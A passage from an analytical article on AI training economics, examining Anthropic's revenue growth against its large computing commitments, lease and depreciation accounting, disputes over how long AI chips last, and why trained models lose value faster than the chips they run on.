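If training costs don't level off, they will take a smaller share of revenue only if revenue grows faster. Revenue has to grow by more than 24 percent a quarter to outpace the 2.4-fold yearly growth in costs that Cottier and colleagues found, and by more than 32 percent to outpace Amodei's threefold. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 47 percent in the third.

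More recent estimates suggest slower growth. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October, an increase of 23 percent in about three months. The company expects growth to slow, possibly by a lot, as its market matures. Williams thinks demand for Claude Code and its other products may be nearing saturation, but he allows that growth could continue and make Anthropic's commitments easy to pay. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown on a run of models that customers disliked, and expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

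Much of that growth has come from existing customers. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, which means customers who were already paying a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. They can hardly increase their spending that much every year. The company estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue comes from customers who break its usage policy or commercial terms, according to Sacra. If it had cut them all off in the third quarter and spent the same amount on computing, that spending would have taken 61 to 63 cents of each dollar of revenue instead of 58.

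Anthropic's contracts and leases commit it to paying $69.8 billion for computing in the twelve months from October 2026, up from an annual rate of $39.5 billion in the third quarter. Some of that may not count as an expense in those twelve months, and the company may buy more. If its computing expense equals the committed sum, Anthropic will need about $120 billion of revenue over the year to keep computing at 58% of it, and about $145 billion to bring computing back to 48%. At the end of October its revenue was running at $80 billion a year.

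## How long chips last and who bears their depreciation

Most of the roughly $70 billion that Anthropic must pay for computing in the year starting October 2026 is for chips that other companies own. Those owners spread the cost of each chip over the years they expect it to be useful and try to recover it from customers like Anthropic. If the chips become obsolete sooner than expected, either the owner loses money or the customer keeps paying for chips it no longer wants.

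### Rent, leases and ownership

Hardware costs appear in a developer's training bill as cloud rent, lease payments, or depreciation on chips the developer owns. Cloud rent is an operating expense, paid out of operating cash flow. US accounting rules treat an operating lease almost the same way. A finance lease is closer to buying the equipment with a loan. The developer records the equipment as an asset and the future lease payments as a debt, then deducts the asset's cost from profit year by year and records the interest separately.

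Suppose a developer earns $3 billion a year before paying for chips and needs $10 billion of servers that last five years. However it gets them, it pays $2.4 billion a year, which is the yearly payment on a five-year loan for that amount at 6.4 percent. The table shows its first year.

| $ billion | Cloud rent or operating lease | Finance lease, or purchase with a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation | 0.60 | 3.00 |
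| Operating profit | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Profit after interest | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Cash flow from operations | 0.60 | 2.36 |
| Cash left after paying for the chips | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The developer has $600 million left in both columns, but its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation are five times as high in the right-hand column because they exclude the cost of the servers and the interest. Profit after interest adds up to $3 billion over the five years in both columns, since the interest shrinks as the developer pays off the debt.

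The life that a company assumes for its equipment helps determine whether a lease is treated as a finance lease or an operating expense. Under US rules, a lease usually counts as a finance lease if it covers about three quarters or more of the equipment's remaining life, though other tests can also apply. A five-year lease on chips with a six-year life covers 83 percent of that life. If the company assumes a seven-year life instead, the same lease covers 71 percent and might become an operating expense.

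PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026) reports that from July 2026 Microsoft assumed its data centres and offices would last 25 years instead of 15. A 15-year lease on a building then covers 60 percent of its assumed life instead of all of it. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said more future leases would become operating leases, which Microsoft leaves out of its capital spending. The company's capital spending forecast for the calendar year was now about $175 billion, although its investment plans had not otherwise changed.

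### How many years a server lasts

A company that buys $10 billion of servers and writes them off evenly records $1.7 billion a year in depreciation over six years, $2 billion over five or $3.3 billion over three. With a three-year life, its profit would be $1.7 billion a year lower than with a six-year life for the first three years, and higher by the same amount for the next three. As with the write-off of models, the shorter life keeps profit lower for as long as the company's spending keeps growing.

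| Company | Life assumed for servers | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6 years | Raised from four in 2022 |
| Alphabet | 6 years | Raised from four in 2023 |
| CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips | 6 years | Raised from five in 2023 |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most | Raised from five in January 2025 |
| Amazon | 5 years for some, 6 for others | Cut from six to five for some in January 2025 |

In the same month, Meta lengthened its estimate of how long its servers last and Amazon shortened its own. Meta's change reduced its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and added $1.00 to its earnings per share, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. Amazon's change raised its depreciation by $1.4 billion, according to a Hudson Labs table. Amazon also decided to retire some equipment early and took a charge of about $920 million in the last quarter of 2024.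 The company's explanation, quoted by Behind the Balance Sheet, was the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. Meta now expects some servers that don't run AI to last seven years, according to Calcalist.

### Burry's charge and the replies

In November 2025, Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, accused the big cloud companies of overstating their profits by assuming longer lives for their equipment. He argued that Nvidia's chips and servers have a product cycle of two to three years, so buying large numbers of them gives a company no reason to expect its equipment to last longer than before. He estimated that Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. According to the newsletter post *The Useful Life Question*, he expected Oracle's earnings to be overstated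 by 26.9 percent and Meta's by 20.8 percent by 2028. INDmoney's *The $176 Billion AI Accounting Trick* quotes him calling the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era".

The $176 billion figure is plausible if servers really last about three years. A company that bought $10 billion of servers at the start of each of three years would record $10 billion of depreciation over that period with a six-year life and $20 billion with a three-year life, a gap equal to one year's purchases. According to Zhang and colleagues, forecasts of capital spending by the four largest US cloud providers exceeded $500 billion for 2026, though that includes buildings. Older servers reduce the gap, because they would have been fully depreciated sooner on a three-year schedule.

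Calling it fraud is harder to justify, because the companies publish the useful lives they assume and the effect of each change. Burry relied on those disclosures for his calculations.

Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that its customers write chips off over four to six years because that is how long they use them, and that A100 chips from 2020 were still busy and profitable. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said that when a contract for a batch of H100 chips from 2022 ended, the company immediately rented them out again at 95 percent of the original price. Analysts at the brokerage Bernstein also thought six years was reasonable, since an old chip costs little to run compared with what it rents for. Burry answered that a chip can be in use without creating much value. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had joked in March 2025 that once the next generation shipped in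 volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away", referring to chips like the H100.

Fortune (2026) describes a stricter test from an investment writer named Brightman, who considers a chip fully depreciated when its revenue no longer covers its running costs, the yearly share of its purchase price and the cost of capital. By that test, he thinks AI hardware lasts much less than five or six years. But an owner who has already paid for a chip will keep renting it out as long as the revenue covers its running costs. An H100 uses roughly 12 cents of electricity an hour, including its share of the server and cooling, so it could rent for well under $1 an hour and still be worth running.

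Both sides can be right, because a chip can work for six years and still lose most of its value in three. The table spreads the cost of $10 billion of servers over the six years they earn money, in proportion to each year's earnings. In the last two columns, those earnings fall by 10 or 30 percent a year.

| $ billion | Even charge over six years | Earnings fall 10% a year | Earnings fall 30% a year |
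|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| Year 2 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Year 3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Year 4 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Year 5 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Year 6 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

If the servers' earnings fall by 30 percent a year, the first-year depreciation charge should be $3.4 billion, about the same as with Burry's shorter life, even though the servers run for six years. After three years they would be worth about $2.6 billion, but a company that spread their cost evenly over the six years would still have them on its books at $5 billion.

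An H100 rented for as much as $8 an hour during the 2023 shortage and about $2 by late 2024, a much steeper fall than in either column. Computing was scarce again in 2026. Anthropic had to buy expensive short-term capacity in the third quarter, and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chips it rents from others were arriving late. Anthropic hasn't said how old its short-term chips were, but customers who can't get enough new chips will pay for old ones.

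So events in 2026 favoured the cloud companies. But a shortage is a poor guide to what a chip bought in 2026 will earn in 2031, after the data centres now under construction have opened. Old chips also use electricity that newer ones would use more efficiently, so a data centre that can't get more power may have good reason to replace a chip that is still making money. Six years seems a defensible estimate of how long a chip stays in use, but spreading its cost evenly over that time probably understates depreciation in the early years, when most of the fleet is new.

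### Who owns Anthropic's chips

Anthropic has hardly any of this depreciation in its own accounts. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, about 5 percent of its computing bill. But by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, up from $50.2 billion six months earlier, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Peterson (2026), an analyst at 22V Research, estimates that Anthropic's deals will take it from 2 gigawatts of computing at the start of 2026 to more than 30 by the end of the decade.

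The leases belong to a plan called Anthropic Direct. Instead of paying a cloud company for finished capacity, Anthropic leases chips itself and puts them in dedicated data centres that partners build and run. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic expects long-term savings from this, and Tully writes that it will buy some chips outright. Anthropic secures buildings early and puts off the decision on chips. Tully says chips and the other equipment inside make up about 80 percent of a data centre's cost. Some of the building and power contracts run for 20 years and the chip leases for five, so a data centre on a 20-year contract will need about four generations of chips.

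| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Ends | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | 2036 | Only if Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2033 | The same, and it can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |
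| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |

The minimums come from the amended filing that Sean describes, and the SpaceX terms come from Zinner (2026), *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. SpaceX bears most of the risk on its chips because Anthropic could leave long before they wear out. Amazon is guaranteed payments for ten years, which is longer than any of the disputed estimates of chip life.

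Some of the leased chips are TPUs, Google's AI processors. Lenders finance a company set up only to buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors reports that one such company has about $35 billion of debt. Broadcom, the chip maker that works with Google on TPUs, guarantees $29 billion of it. Forkast describes this guarantee as a promise about what the chips will be worth later. If they lose value faster than expected, Broadcom would therefore bear much of the loss. In October 2026, banks announced another such arrangement, worth $63 billion, with the first deliveries due in 2027 (EconoTimes, *Banks Announce $63 Billion Financing Arrangement for Anthropic*, 2026).

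Broadcom has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of cash rent on equipment it leases to the company. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the notes carry 9 percent interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter. A $1 billion note left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion. Rent paid this way still reduces Anthropic's profit as it uses the chips, but Anthropic pays no cash until much later, and may never pay any because the notes can convert into shares. An estimate of training costs based on Anthropic's cash flow would therefore leave out this rent.

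### Why the reported totals differ

Anthropic left the total for its computing commitments blank in its first public filing, so journalists added up different parts of it. Within three weeks, their estimates ranged from $542 billion to $900 billion.

| Total | Who reported it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $542 billion to $567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of contracts, plus an estimate for TPU computing from 2028 to 2031 |
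| $630 billion | Tully | Seven named contracts |
| $671.5 billion | AIStockWire | Signed contracts at face value, including upper limits that Anthropic may never reach |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | At least $475 billion of cloud purchases, plus chip leases |
| About $800 billion | Parekh | Commitments added up by partner |
| $895.4 billion | Sean | Anthropic's own total in the amendment of 2 November |
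| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | Anthropic's own total in the amendment of 10 November |

Only the last two are Anthropic's own totals, and they include leases and other purchases as well as cloud contracts. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the latest. Neither total includes the TPU estimate of $125 billion to $150 billion, which depends on how much capacity arrives and at what price. Adding that estimate to the latest total would bring it to more than $1 trillion.

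Some other differences come from dates and definitions. Global Data Center Hub notes that about $245 billion of further obligations came after the end of June, so a total based on the half-year accounts is much too low. Parekh counts about $161 billion for TPU leases through Broadcom, while KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* gives $125.2 billion for a five-year lease. Forlini says the lower figure excludes interest, which may explain part of the gap. She also dates the $417 billion of contracts to 31 December 2025, which must be a mistake, because Anthropic's purchase commitments and unstarted leases totalled only about $105 billion then.

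Investors also need to know how much Anthropic would still owe if it needed less computing. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable, almost exactly Tully's figure of 70 percent of $630 billion, and another $218 billion as partly cancellable. It also lists $730.4 billion of OpenAI contracts, most of which have no published cancellation terms.

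### What a developer can still cut

These contracts weaken the argument that a developer could become profitable by training less. In the earlier example, a developer earned $10 billion a year after paying the cost of serving customers and spent $6 billion on training. If the whole $6 billion is rent on computing it can't cancel, stopping training saves nothing. The developer makes $4 billion that year either way, but if it stops training, it then starts to lose customers.

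A developer that cut back on training could use the spare chips to serve more customers. At a 75 percent gross margin, $6 billion of computing supports $24 billion of revenue, so a developer with a queue of customers would gain a lot by moving chips from research to sales. Anthropic has said that demand has always exceeded its computing capacity. But when demand is weak, which is also when a developer most needs to save money, the spare chips would sit idle. The developer might as well train on them, since that would cost little beyond the electricity and the researchers' pay.

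Anthropic's one large option for cutting its computing commitments is to cancel its SpaceX contracts. These will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would stop paying by about the end of June 2027. That would save up to $37 billion a year, nearly as much as its whole computing bill at the third-quarter rate. But SpaceX can cancel on the same terms, so Anthropic could also lose those chips when it needs them.

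According to EconoTimes, Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion in computing costs by the end of 2030. That is about half of the total, and the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. After the first year's bill, costs would average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 through 2030, roughly three times the annual rate in the third quarter of 2026. If computing still took 58 percent of revenue, Anthropic would need about $200 billion a year in sales, compared with an annual rate of $80 billion at the end of October.

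Customers have promised Anthropic far less than it has promised its suppliers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, and that by June customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic has been trying to move large customers to multi-year contracts with minimum spending by offering lower prices. Amodei has said that the company plans for slow growth, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks could happen. According to Sean, Anthropic had about $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit at the end of September, twice what it owed for the next year.

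Missing a payment would be worse for Anthropic than having idle chips. KSL reports that certain defaults could make much of Anthropic's lease obligations due immediately and stop it from using Broadcom's $42 billion to pay them. A developer in that position would have to cut other spending, such as staff or marketing, instead of computing.

### Why a model doesn't last as long as its chips

Chips go on to other work when a training run ends, so writing them off over five or six years isn't a reason to write off the models trained on them over the same period.

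Suppose a developer owns $10 billion of servers with a five-year life and uses all of them for three months to train one model. The run uses up three of the servers' sixty months, so the model's cost includes $500 million of depreciation, along with electricity and staff. The other $9.5 billion will count toward the cost of later models or of serving customers. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* priced training runs this way.

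The $500 million is now part of the model's cost, and the developer has to recover it while customers still want that model. If the developer spread this cost over five years, $400 million would remain on its books after one year. If it wrote the cost down at the rate a frontier version loses market share, about $20 million would remain after the same year. Zhang and colleagues write that spreading model development over the life of the chips "has no basis in our estimates". They find that versions lose value at four to eighteen times the rates now used for software, research and the hardware that models run on.

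A developer can be right to write off its servers over five years and a model trained on them over seven months, because chips lose value when better chips come out, while a model loses value when a rival releases a better one.

If a developer signs a five-year lease for too many chips and half of them sit idle, counting the idle chips' rent as part of its latest model's cost would overstate that cost. The developer should deduct that rent from profit in the year it pays for the idle capacity, because no model's revenue will recover it.
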